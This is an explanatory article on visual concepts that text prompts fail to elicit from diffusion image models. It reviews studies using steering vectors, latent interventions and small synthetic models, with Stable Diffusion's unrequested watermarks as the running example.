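# Concepts in diffusion models that text prompts cannot elicit and how to find them

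## How prompts control an image model, and what it means for one to fail

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture, guided by a written description called the prompt. Prompts work well enough for most everyday objects and styles, but not for some visual properties. For example, Stable Diffusion, a widely studied model whose weights anyone can download, sometimes adds an unwanted watermark (the faint logo or line of text that photo agencies lay over their pictures), yet typing "watermark" does not reliably produce one, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models*.

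In this research, a concept is a visual property that an image either has or lacks, such as an object, a style, a colour or a watermark. If a concept appears in a model's images, something inside the network must produce it, so some researchers look for concepts in the numbers the network computes as it generates an image. To judge this work, readers need to know how a prompt affects the image.

### From noise to picture

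Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that most later models build on. Training takes a real image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to shrink the average squared error of that estimate:

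$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the network can't recover the exact noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the best possible output under this loss is the average noise given the noisy image.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from random noise $x_T$ and repeats one small correction:

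$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,\big(x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big) + \sigma_t z$$

The step subtracts the estimated noise, multiplied by $b_t=(1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, and then rescales the result by $a_t=1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the small share of noise that step $t$ added during training, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to that step, and $z$ is a little fresh noise, which the last step leaves out. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps; later samplers often need a few dozen. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise changes, so any claim about what a prompt does has to be about the share of images that show the effect.

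Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. In the design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), an encoder shrinks the image to a smaller grid of numbers, a network denoises that grid (written $z_t$ at step $t$), and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. In earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, this network is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid down to a narrow middle layer (the bottleneck) and then expands it again. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, can replace the U-Net, and many newer image models use one.

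### How the words get in

A second network, the text encoder, cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a list of vectors, the prompt embedding. The denoising network never receives the text itself, only this list. In a U-Net the list enters through cross-attention layers:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The layer computes the queries $Q$ from the image and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the prompt embedding, using a separate learned matrix for each. At every position in the image, it scores that position's query against every token's key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the tokens' values. With the prompt "a woman with glasses", the weight for "glasses" should be large at positions around the eyes. Researchers often draw these weights as a heat map to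 see which parts of the image a word affects.

Newer transformer models have no separate cross-attention layer. They process text and image tokens in one joint attention step, where each token can draw on all the others, as *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes.

Training with captions uses the same loss as before, with the caption's embedding as an extra input. To predict the noise in a watermarked photo, the network has to model the watermark whether or not the caption mentions it. But only captions can link the watermark to a word, so if they never mention it, training doesn't teach the network to draw it when prompted.

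### Guidance and negative prompts

Left alone, a model often follows its prompt loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they discard the caption at random some of the time, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. During generation the network runs both ways at each step, and the sampler combines the two outputs:

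$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt and $w$ the guidance strength. The same expression can be written as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$, which makes the mechanism easier to see. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and guidance exaggerates it. Turning $w$ up therefore can't be expected to rescue a word that makes no relevant difference to begin with.

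A negative prompt, which lists what the user doesn't want, replaces the empty prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined its effect in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps. The word "glasses" in an ordinary prompt attached to the head within the first four steps, but as a negative prompt it took until the eighth, because a face has to form before the prompt can act on it. The negative prompt's noise estimate contains the object, so subtracting it cancels the matching part of the main estimate and removes the object. Applied too early, a negative prompt can add the object instead. When "glasses" was used as a negative prompt during only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that had none without it. The timings come from ten pairs of prompts with ten random seeds each, so the exact step numbers are uncertain, but the cancellation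 account follows closely from the formula.

On that account, a negative prompt can only cancel what its own words would elicit, so a concept that prompts can't elicit is also hard to remove with a negative prompt. Negative prompts also have ordinary engineering limits. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) notes that they can lose effect in models that generate in very few steps.

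Writing "no watermark" in the ordinary prompt is different because it subtracts nothing. The text encoder has to convey the "no", and models are poor at this. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *NegT2IBench* and found that nine did worse on a single negated statement ("a non-red cup") than on a single positive one. For colour, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. For 41.5% of all failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt ruled out. So when a watermark appears despite "no watermark" in the prompt, the model's difficulty with negation may be more to blame than anything specific to watermarks.

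### Neurons, directions and features

Instead of changing the prompt, researchers can change the numbers inside the network. A *weight* is a number that is set in training and stays the same for every image. An *activation* is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes while generating a particular image. A *neuron* is one entry in such a list, although a few papers use the word for a single weight. A *direction* is a pattern across the whole list, with a set amount for each neuron. Researchers call a direction a *feature* when it is meant to represent one concept. They can *steer* the model by adding a direction to its activations during generation, or *ablate* a neuron, weight or feature by setting it to zero to see what disappears from the image.

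Some concepts have their own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Switching that neuron off to remove cats may also make the model worse at handling cars.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in very small networks that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, such as five features in two dimensions, if each feature is rarely active. The features then share neurons and interfere somewhat when several are active together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove that superposition caused them.

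A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the sharing. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a frozen model's activations, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets it out in two steps. The encoder turns an activation $h$ with $D$ entries into a code $z$ with many more, $K \gg D$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code as $\hat h$. One common loss, which *Position* (2025) also describes, adds a penalty on the size of the code:

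$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The reconstruction term keeps the code accurate enough to rebuild the activation. The sparsity term pushes most of the code's entries to zero, so that only a few features represent each activation.

An invented example with two neurons and three features shows what the penalty does. Let the decoder's direction for grass be (1, 0), for brick (0, 1) and for watermark (0.6, 0.8). Each neuron now serves two concepts, since the watermark uses both. Suppose the neurons read (3, 4). Three units of grass plus four of brick would explain that exactly, and so would five units of watermark. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the codes sum to 7 and 5, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, and the watermark reading wins. (A code of 4.95 does slightly better still, because this penalty also pulls values down a little.)

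A picture that really contained grass and brick at those strengths would give the same two numbers, and the SAE would decode it incorrectly. The SAE is therefore reliable only if such pictures are rare.

A reading of (5, 4) is made of two units of grass and five of watermark. Setting the first neuron to zero gives (0, 4), removing the grass but leaving much of the watermark. Subtracting five units of the watermark direction gives (2, 0), which is only the grass. This is why editing features can work better than editing neurons, but the example is the most favourable case because the directions are known and correct. In practice, a learned feature may mix concepts or split one into pieces. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) provided the early evidence that SAE features are easier to interpret than the output of comparable methods, but that evidence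 came from text, not images.

### Counting successes

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) provides a measure for comparing prompts with changes inside the model. The reachability of a concept under a given method is the share of images made by that method that contain the concept. The method can be a prompt, a vector added inside the network, or anything else that produces images. A method elicits a concept if it makes the concept appear clearly more often than it does when it isn't requested.

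Suppose a model makes 100 images from prompts that don't mention watermarks, and 2 of the images contain one. When "watermark" is added to the same prompts, 3 of 100 images contain one. When a vector is added to the model's activations, 70 of 100 do. The watermark's reachability is then 3% by prompt and 70% by internal change, compared with a base rate of 2%.

The rise from 2 to 3 could easily be chance. With 100 images per condition, chance alone moves the difference by about two percentage points, and detecting a true rise from 2% to 3% with reasonable reliability would take nearly 4,000 images per condition. So the prompt has not elicited the watermark, although a small real effect remains possible. The 70 is too high to be explained by chance. But all these counts depend on the accuracy of the method used to make them, usually a separate classifier, or detector, that checks each image.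 A detector that wrongly flags 2 in 100 clean images would produce the whole base rate even if no image contained the watermark.

The source of the vector also affects what a high score shows. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compute theirs from example images of the target concept, so the vector carries information that the user's prompt never had. A high score therefore shows that the network can draw the concept when given a suitable vector, but not that the network already contained that vector.

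### Four ways to come up short

"The prompt doesn't work" covers at least four situations, which can look much the same from the keyboard.

| Situation | Unasked | With the prompts tried | With an internal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears unasked but not on request | Sometimes | About as often as unasked | May work |
| Appears only through an internal change | Almost never | Almost never | Often |
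| Has no settled word | Any rate | Depends on finding a description | May work |
| Was never learned | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

The watermark is the standard example of a concept that a model draws unasked but not on request. Liu and colleagues call anything a model draws without a mention in the prompt an implicit concept, and they conjecture that this happens because some training images contain the concept but their captions don't mention it. Some implicit concepts can also be drawn on request. For example, a model may put trees behind a house unasked and also draw trees well when the prompt mentions them.

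A concept that can be brought out only by changing the model's internals leaves no such trace in ordinary images. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) describe this situation in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, using cognitive science's distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it when called for). Their small models gained the ability to combine two concepts in a new way before ordinary prompts could bring it out.

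When a concept has no settled word, a prompt may fail because of the user's vocabulary rather than the model. For example, a viewer might immediately recognise a particular unevenness of light but be unable to name it. A long description might still elicit it, in which case the concept was reachable by prompt all along. Such concepts are also hard to fit into the usual definitions. *Position* identifies concepts through natural-language descriptions, which makes sense for labelling features, but a visual property can recur in images before anyone has a phrase for it.

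The last situation, a concept the model never learned, is easily mistaken for one that only an internal change brings out, because prompts fail in both cases. If an internal change produces the concept, the model has some ability to generate it. A failed change is much weaker evidence of inability, because a different one might have worked. Park and colleagues could draw a stronger conclusion because they followed their models through training. Early on, none of the methods they tried produced the target. Later, the internal methods began to succeed at about the same point across runs.

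### Why "no prompt works" is always provisional

A single working prompt disproves the claim that no prompt can elicit a concept, but proving the claim is much harder because there are too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{20}$ five-word strings, and a machine that made a million images a second would need about three million years to try each one once. Real prompts can be much longer. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 accepts up to 4,500 tokens, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 renders full infographic grids and readable ten-pixel text*.

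If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from those five-word strings all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of the strings work, which still leaves room for $3\times10^{17}$ successful prompts. Even this bound doesn't strictly apply in practice, because researchers write the prompts that occur to them instead of drawing at random. They should therefore claim only that a concept is unreachable by a stated set of prompts. That claim is stronger if the set includes synonyms, descriptions and prompts found by automated search, and stronger still if there is independent reason to expect failure, such as training captions that never mention the concept. Small models built for research are easier to cover. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues use captions with one fixed template and 54 combinations of shapes and colours, so it is possible to try them all.

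In commercial products, the text a person types may not be the text the image model receives. In one demonstration from The Decoder's report on Qwen-Image-2.0, a language model first expanded a short input into a longer prompt. A failure in such a system could come from the rewriting.

Instead of trying prompts one after another, a researcher can adjust the prompt embedding directly, adding a vector $v$ to the text encoder's output and tuning $v$ until the concept appears. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues do this with the model's weights frozen. The tuned embedding will nearly always match no prompt, because the text encoder maps prompts to isolated points in a high-dimensional space, and almost every position between those points corresponds to no text. A researcher can find the prompt with the closest embedding, but switching to that embedding changes the network's input, and the concept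 may disappear. Tuning the embedding is therefore an internal change to the model's computation, even though it only alters the denoising network's input. When it produces the concept and prompts don't, it shows that the denoising network can draw the concept from some input, but whether any prompt produces that input remains an open question.

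## Small models trained to show when prompts fail

Stable Diffusion learned from billions of captioned pictures, too many for anyone to check. When a prompt fails, the concept may have been rare in those pictures, missing from the captions, or nearly always paired with something else, and an outsider has trouble telling which. Some researchers therefore train small models on simple pictures they make themselves. They know every concept and caption in the training data, and they can change one detail and train again.

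Park and colleagues used such models to study when a model gains an ability during training and when prompts begin to elicit it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues damaged the training data in specific ways and measured how well prompts and internal changes then worked. Both found internal changes that succeed where prompts fail. The two papers seem to differ on what happens when captions leave out a concept, which Liu and colleagues suspect is the cause in the case of watermarks.

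### An ability that comes before the prompt works

Park and colleagues' main experiment used tiny pictures of a single circle that varied in colour and size. They trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each, then asked for small blue circles, a combination the models had never seen.

The prompt in this experiment is a list of numbers rather than words. The numbers give the circle's size and its amounts of red, green and blue, and small embedding networks turn the list into a vector $h$ for the U-Net. A classifier checks the colour and size of each generated circle. It made no errors on a held-out set of pictures from the same source.

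For a while, a model that receives the numbers for a small blue circle draws something close to one of its training classes. Which property comes out right first depends on what the researchers call concept signal. If $G$ is the process that turns concept values $z$ into a picture, the signal of concept $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

or how much the picture changes when that concept changes. Models learned colour sooner when the red and blue contrasted more strongly, and size sooner when the large and small circles differed more.

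Later in training, the outputs turn sharply towards the right answer. Park and colleagues suspected that by this point the network could already vary colour and size separately, even where the plain prompt still failed. To test this, they applied two methods to copies of the model saved at different points in training.

*Linear latent intervention* changes the vector $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

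To get $h_{\text{blue}}$, the researchers embed a very pure blue, with RGB value (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and project $h$ onto the result. They get $h_{\text{large}}$ the same way from a large size value, then try several strengths for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The procedure uses no pictures of small blue circles.

*Overprompting* exaggerates the prompt without changing the network. If the ordinary blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the researchers enter values as extreme as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).

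Both methods produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps on in all five runs. Plain prompts reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. Classifier-free guidance also helped only after the sharp turn.

The comparison somewhat favours overprompting, because the researchers tried five strengths and reported the best. One of the five was the ordinary blue, so overprompting could hardly score lower than the plain prompt. But picking the best of five wouldn't produce a jump from failure to near-perfect accuracy at the same point in every run.

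Another problem is that overprompting is still prompting. It uses the same input as ordinary prompts, but with values outside the range used in training. So the small blue circle was unreachable only by prompts within that range. Latent intervention changes a vector inside the model, so it is better evidence of an ability that the input doesn't bring out.

To investigate why plain prompts start working later than the other two methods, Park and colleagues took the embedding networks from the end of training and put them into earlier copies of the same model. In some runs, the plain prompt then produced small blue circles from about the point in training when the other two methods began to work. In those runs, the U-Net could already draw the circles, but the original embedding networks hadn't yet learned to translate the prompt. In other runs the swap didn't help, so late translation can't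 be the whole explanation.

The researchers hypothesize from these results that generative models in general acquire abilities suddenly and consistently during training, but that plain prompts may not elicit these *hidden capabilities*.

The study also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" or "with hat". One model trained on men with hats, men without hats and women without hats. When prompted for a woman with a hat, it mostly drew women without one, even after 2 million training steps. Latent interventions began to produce women with hats at around 500,000 steps. The prompt is a fixed code with one setting for each property, so there is no synonym or longer description to try instead. This makes it the study's clearest case of a concept that an internal change can produce but ordinary prompts can't.

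### Why models drift towards what they have seen

In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether the early drift towards trained classes depends on images. They used clusters of points instead, one cluster per concept, each lying along its own axis. They trained a network to output whatever point it receives and tested it on a point that combines all the concepts.

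For a network with a single linear layer, they could work out the learning exactly. Let $\mu_p$ be the distance of cluster $p$ from the origin (its signal), $r_p$ the spread of its points, and $k$ the number of clusters. With a weight matrix $W$, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\big\|(W-I)A^{1/2}\big\|^2,\qquad A_{pp} = r_p^2 + \frac{\mu_p^2}{k}$$

where $A$ is diagonal. If training starts from zero weights, it follows that the network's grasp of concept $p$ grows as $1-e^{-A_{pp}t}$. Take two concepts with signals 1 and 2 and a spread of 0.05 each. The values of $A_{pp}$ are about 0.5 and 2, so the network learns the stronger concept four times as fast. Until the weaker one catches up, the output for the combined point lies close to the stronger concept's cluster.

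Deeper networks first head for the combined point, then swing towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and only later return. Yang and colleagues found the same detour in a text-conditioned diffusion model. The detour therefore seems to come from the structure of the data and the depth of the network. Their theory describes a model's outputs, so it explains why a prompt would temporarily fail, but it doesn't show that an internal change would work during that time.

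### Vectors fitted to example pictures

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used real captions and slightly richer pictures. Each picture shows two shapes on a black background, one partly covering the other, with a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". There are three shapes and three colours, and the two shapes in a picture always differ in colour. This gives 54 combinations, and the full dataset has 1,000 pictures of each. The image model is a U-Net with 3.7 million weights, and a frozen, ready-made text encoder processes the captions.

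To steer the model, the researchers collect pictures of the target combination and fit a vector $v$ to them:

$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y_s, v)\big\|^2$$

This is the ordinary training loss, with pictures $x_0$ of the target and a starting prompt $y_s$, but training changes only $v$. After 5,000 steps, the researchers add the same $v$ whenever they generate an image. They tried adding it in two places, the prompt embedding and the output of the U-Net's bottleneck.

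Each measurement is an average over four models trained from different random starts, with 100 images generated per model. The classifiers agreed with human labels on 96.63% of a test set of generated images, so small differences between scores mean little.

With the full dataset, prompts and vectors in the prompt embedding both reached the targets more than 90% of the time. Vectors at the bottleneck did worse the more the target differed from the starting prompt.

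### Rare concepts and concepts that always occur together

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues then made single concepts rarer, for example by removing pictures with a square in front. Reachability declined slowly until the concept appeared in about 1% of the pictures (540 of 54,000), then fell steeply. Below that level, steering usually held up better than prompting. A model trained on CelebA showed a similar drop when hats appeared in less than about 1% of pictures.

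The 1% figure can't be a general rule, because large models can learn from a much smaller share of their training images. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images three versions of Stable Diffusion needed before they could imitate a given face or art style. Training a new model for each possible count would cost millions of dollars, so they sorted people and styles by how often they appear in the training data and looked for the count at which imitation jumps. They found it at 200 to 600 images. In a dataset of 2.3 billion, 600 images is roughly one in four million. A fixed number doesn't fit every case either, since 1% of the 16,000 CelebA pictures is only 160.

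Verma and colleagues also counted only images whose captions name the person or style. Their threshold is therefore the number of images with such captions that a model needs, and a watermark could appear in millions of pictures without meeting it if the captions don't mention it.

Their result also casts doubt on an explanation from Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 often fails to draw a beaker and suggested that beakers are too rare in its training data. By their own estimate, about 52,000 training captions contain the word, nearly a hundred times the highest imitation threshold. That threshold was measured for faces and art styles and may differ for beakers, but rarity still looks like a weak explanation. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also fitted a steering vector to 200 pictures of beakers. It turned some unrelated images into beakers and barely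 changed those that already showed one. They show examples of this but give no success rate.

Prompts can also fail when concepts always occur together in the training data. In one dataset, the shape at the back was blue exactly when it was a circle. Prompts then couldn't produce one property without the other, such as a blue triangle or a red circle at the back. Steering did so moderately often, especially through the prompt embedding. As the researchers added more pictures of blue shapes that weren't circles, such shapes became much easier to produce. Circles that weren't blue also became easier to produce, though less consistently. The model seems to have learned something about circles from the added pictures, even though they showed only other shapes in blue.

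The researchers tried to separate rainbows from colour in Stable Diffusion by steering it towards black-and-white rainbows. Some images gained a grey arc, others lost the rainbow or turned into something like wood grain, and some kept their colours.

### Captions that leave a concept out

In the experiment closest to the watermark case, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues kept all the pictures but removed information from all the captions. To leave out the back colour, they changed "a red triangle behind a green square" to "a triangle behind a green square" and made the same cut in all the other captions. The training set still had as many red triangles as before, but the captions no longer specified which triangles at the back were red.

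Afterwards, prompts controlled the properties that were still in the captions but had almost no effect on the missing one, which was correct about as often as by chance. Steering beat prompting at every level of omission but still did not produce the targets reliably. When captions described fewer than two of the four properties (two shapes and two colours), average accuracy fell below 0.30.

An accuracy somewhat below 0.30 could still be well above chance. A model that fills in all the missing properties at random would hit the full target once in 18 images when captions give only the front shape, and once in 54 when they are empty. In the CelebA version, however, reachability was about what guessing would give, at roughly 50% when captions omitted either sex or hats and 25% when they omitted both. The same fitting procedure had worked on CelebA models with full captions, so a badly chosen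 procedure doesn't explain the failure.

These models can evidently draw the missing property, since they give the back shape the right colour half the time when only two colours are possible. They lack an input that controls the choice. As with uncaptioned watermarks, training never tied the property to any text, so the network had to read the colour from the noisy picture instead. In a new image, the starting noise probably determines the colour.

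If that is right, a vector in the prompt embedding has to work through a channel that never learned to carry the information. A vector at the bottleneck acts closer to where the colour is represented, but adding the same numbers at every generation step is a crude way to control the colour. These experiments don't rule out that a search through single neurons or learned features might find a better way.

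*Moving Alphabet* (2026) supports the main finding with text-to-video models trained on captions that were complete except for one property: size, direction or colour. Prompts couldn't control the missing property unless it could be inferred from the rest of the caption. Each training run also developed its own bias towards certain values of that property instead of reproducing their proportions in the training data. Averages over several models, like those in the shapes experiment, could hide such biases. Because of these biases, how often a model draws an uncaptioned concept, such as a watermark, may be a poor guide to how common the concept was in training.

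### Why a similar experiment looked more hopeful

Park and colleagues also removed information from prompts, and their internal methods did much better. They trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, masking the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles, and then tested the models on blue triangles.

The more prompts they masked, the more slowly the model learned to draw blue triangles. With enough masking, a request for a blue triangle gave a purple one, and with complete masking a red one. The researchers describe this with a simple equation in which the model's colour value $z_1$ (0 for red, 1 for blue) and shape value $z_2$ (1 for triangle) move to minimise

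$$L(z_1,z_2) = \big((1-s\alpha)-z_1\big)^2+(1-z_2)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the percentage of masked prompts and $s = 0.01$. At 50% masking, the minimum lies at $z_1 = 0.5$, halfway between red and blue, which matches the purple triangles.

At that same 50%, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 training steps, while plain prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. The experiment differs from caption omission in almost every important respect, which weakens it as evidence that poor captions only hide a concept and that stronger prompting can elicit it.

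| | Masking the word "red" | Omitting a property from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Captions affected | Half of those for red triangles | All |
| Do other captions name the property? | Yes | No |
| Is the target in the training pictures? | No | Yes |
| Method compared with plain prompts | Exaggerated blue in the prompt | Vector fitted to example pictures |
| Result of that method | 100% accuracy | Below 0.30 with fewer than two properties captioned |

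In the masking experiment, the model could still learn what "red" and "blue" mean from the circles and the unmasked triangles. Even if all the red triangles had been masked, the labelled circles would have remained. The model had difficulty applying blue to triangles, and a stronger blue signal overcame this. When every caption omits colour, there is no blue signal to strengthen.

Real captions often fall in between. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that 431 of Stable Diffusion's training captions contain "walking left", about one in 8,000 of the more than 3.45 million that contain "walking". They fitted a vector to 200 pictures of people walking left, but it often had little effect. Some people turned left and others turned right, although none of the 200 pictures showed people walking right. With so few captions giving a direction, the outcome looks more like omission than partial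 masking.

### Does the vector find the concept or supply it?

One objection to steering with fitted vectors is that the network may not have learned the concept, and the vector may have added it from the example pictures.

The vectors are large enough to make this plausible. In the shapes experiment, the prompt-embedding vector has 5,120 adjustable numbers and the bottleneck vector has 8,192, compared with 12,288 numbers in a picture. Each vector could store what the example pictures have in common, but not just one picture, because it has to work for every starting noise.

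*CLASP* (2026) shows that fitted components do pick up content in this way. It adds small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to an image model so that the model can draw particular objects from a few photographs. All six captions for a backpack had described it as red. When the researchers deleted "red" from them, the adapter took on the colour, and images made with a prompt that named no colour resembled the real backpack more closely (a gain of 0.054 on a similarity score). For seven objects whose captions had never named such a property, the average change was 0.002. An adapter is more flexible than a single added vector, so this doesn't prove that steering vectors do the same. But the fitting in the omission experiment has the same form, since it uses pictures of a red triangle and a starting prompt that doesn't mention red.

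The hardest case to interpret comes from the experiments on rare concepts. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed from the training data every picture with a square in front. Prompts could then no longer produce a red triangle behind a green square, but a vector in the prompt embedding still produced this arrangement in more than 50% of images.

The pictures used to fit the vector show a green square in front, so the vector could have supplied the new position. We can't tell from this result alone how far the model had worked out for itself that a shape it knew at the back could also stand in front.

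Steering with a vector can't produce every target. When captions omitted a property, the pictures used to fit the vector again showed the complete target, but steering still fell well short. In another case, people turned right after steering towards the left. For some targets with a shape or colour in a new position, every method in the study scored close to zero. Example pictures are therefore not enough by themselves, and success must depend on something the network has already learned.

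A direct test would compare a model trained on pictures with squares only at the back to one trained on pictures with no squares. Researchers would fit a vector in each model to the same pictures of front squares. If both models then draw front squares equally often, the vector is supplying the square. If only the model trained on squares draws them, the vector relies on something that model learned in training.

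That comparison doesn't show where the *position* comes from. To settle this, the researchers could fit a vector that brings a shape to the front using only circles and triangles, then apply it to a prompt with a square at the back. If the square appeared in front, that arrangement could not have come from the example pictures, because none of them would have contained a square.

The question stays open until someone runs such controls. Fitting a vector also requires example pictures of the target, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to obtain. This limit is more serious when searching for unknown concepts, since nobody can collect pictures of a concept before knowing what it is.

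The objection mostly doesn't apply to the latent interventions of Park and colleagues. They build their directions from the model's own embeddings of "blue" and "large", without any pictures of the target, so the combination has to come from the network. But their method needs an input that already represents each concept, and a concept missing from every caption has no such input.

### Evidence from larger models

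Newer and much larger models still fail at simple requests. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, developed a way to estimate which outcomes a given set of prompts can reach. Suppose a property has $N$ possible values. A value that appears with probability at least $p$ is absent from all of $m$ random images with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any such value is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

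$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

images (and in their theorem at least $N$). For a count from 0 to 20 objects, with $p = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, that is about 600.

Cheng and colleagues asked several models for 0 to 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. The best, FLUX-s, typically drew more objects when asked for more, but missed the requested number by 3.5 on average. The models were worse at putting an object in a requested part of the image, and prompts couldn't control colour saturation. These results are for fixed sentence patterns, and other wordings might do better. The researchers also treated the models as black boxes, so their tests don't show whether changing a model's internals would work where prompts fail.

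Captions could still be the reason prompts fail in small models. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) compares 15 ways of captioning the same images, with the model and training procedure unchanged. The amount of information in the captions predicted how low the training loss fell, but their length didn't. But a lower loss doesn't show which concepts became easier to elicit.

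Other work brings out concepts in larger models without example pictures. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies unusual requests such as "an Eiffel tower made of water" in Stable Diffusion 3 and two versions of FLUX. At every joint-attention layer, the method finds the main directions in which the prompt's token vectors differ from one another and stretches them by a factor of 1.3, which keeps "tower" and "water" further apart. Stretching alone sometimes pushed the vectors away from the prompt's meaning, so a second step rotates the remaining directions towards the difference between the prompt's embedding and that of an empty prompt.

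Human ratings of how well Stable Diffusion 3 followed prompts for objects with unusual properties rose from 33.3 to 85.2. Most other scores also improved, but GPT-4o's ratings of one FLUX model on complex prompts fell from 78.1 to 72.3. Since the method needs no further training, the models must already have been able to draw most of these things. Park and colleagues had found a hint of this in a small check on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where overprompting improved unusual combinations.

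The prompt's information can also get lost before it reaches the image network. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) looks at prompts like "Earth is a purple planet", where models tend to ignore the colour. Its method guides image generation with information from the text encoder's intermediate layers, which retain more about the colour than the final embedding does. This is consistent with the runs in which new embedding networks were enough to make the small circle model work.

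Both methods amplify or recover something that the user's prompt already contains. Their results support the idea that models have hidden capabilities for unusual combinations of familiar, captioned concepts. If captions never named a concept, the prompt contains nothing for these methods to amplify.

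## What released models draw unasked and what they leave out

Researchers who train a small model control what it learns, but when they study a released model, they often have little more than its images. Those images can show what the model adds unasked and what it tends to leave out, though they are weaker evidence of what it can draw.

### Asking Stable Diffusion for a watermark

Liu and colleagues tested whether asking Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a watermark makes one more likely. Their example prompt describes a kitten on a pink blanket and ends with the word "watermark". Across 1,000 samples, the correlation between asking for a watermark and getting one was -0.08 (p = 0.21). A correlation of 1 would mean watermarks appeared exactly when requested, and 0 would mean the request made no difference.

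These figures don't quite fit together. With 1,000 independent samples, a correlation of -0.08 gives a p-value of about 0.01. It would take roughly 250 samples to give 0.21. The conclusion holds either way. Suppose half the prompts asked for a watermark and 11% of all the images had one. The correlation would then mean that watermarks appeared in about 8.5% of images with the request and 13.5% without it. Even with only 250 samples, the margin of error allows the request to increase the true rate by only two or three percentage points.

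So adding this word to ordinary descriptions doesn't elicit watermarks, but they do appear unasked. When Liu and colleagues used captions of web pictures as prompts, a watermark classifier flagged 11% of the model's images, though some of these may be false alarms. After the model was trained further on pictures without watermarks, the classifier still flagged 7% of its images, and it isn't clear how many of those really had one.

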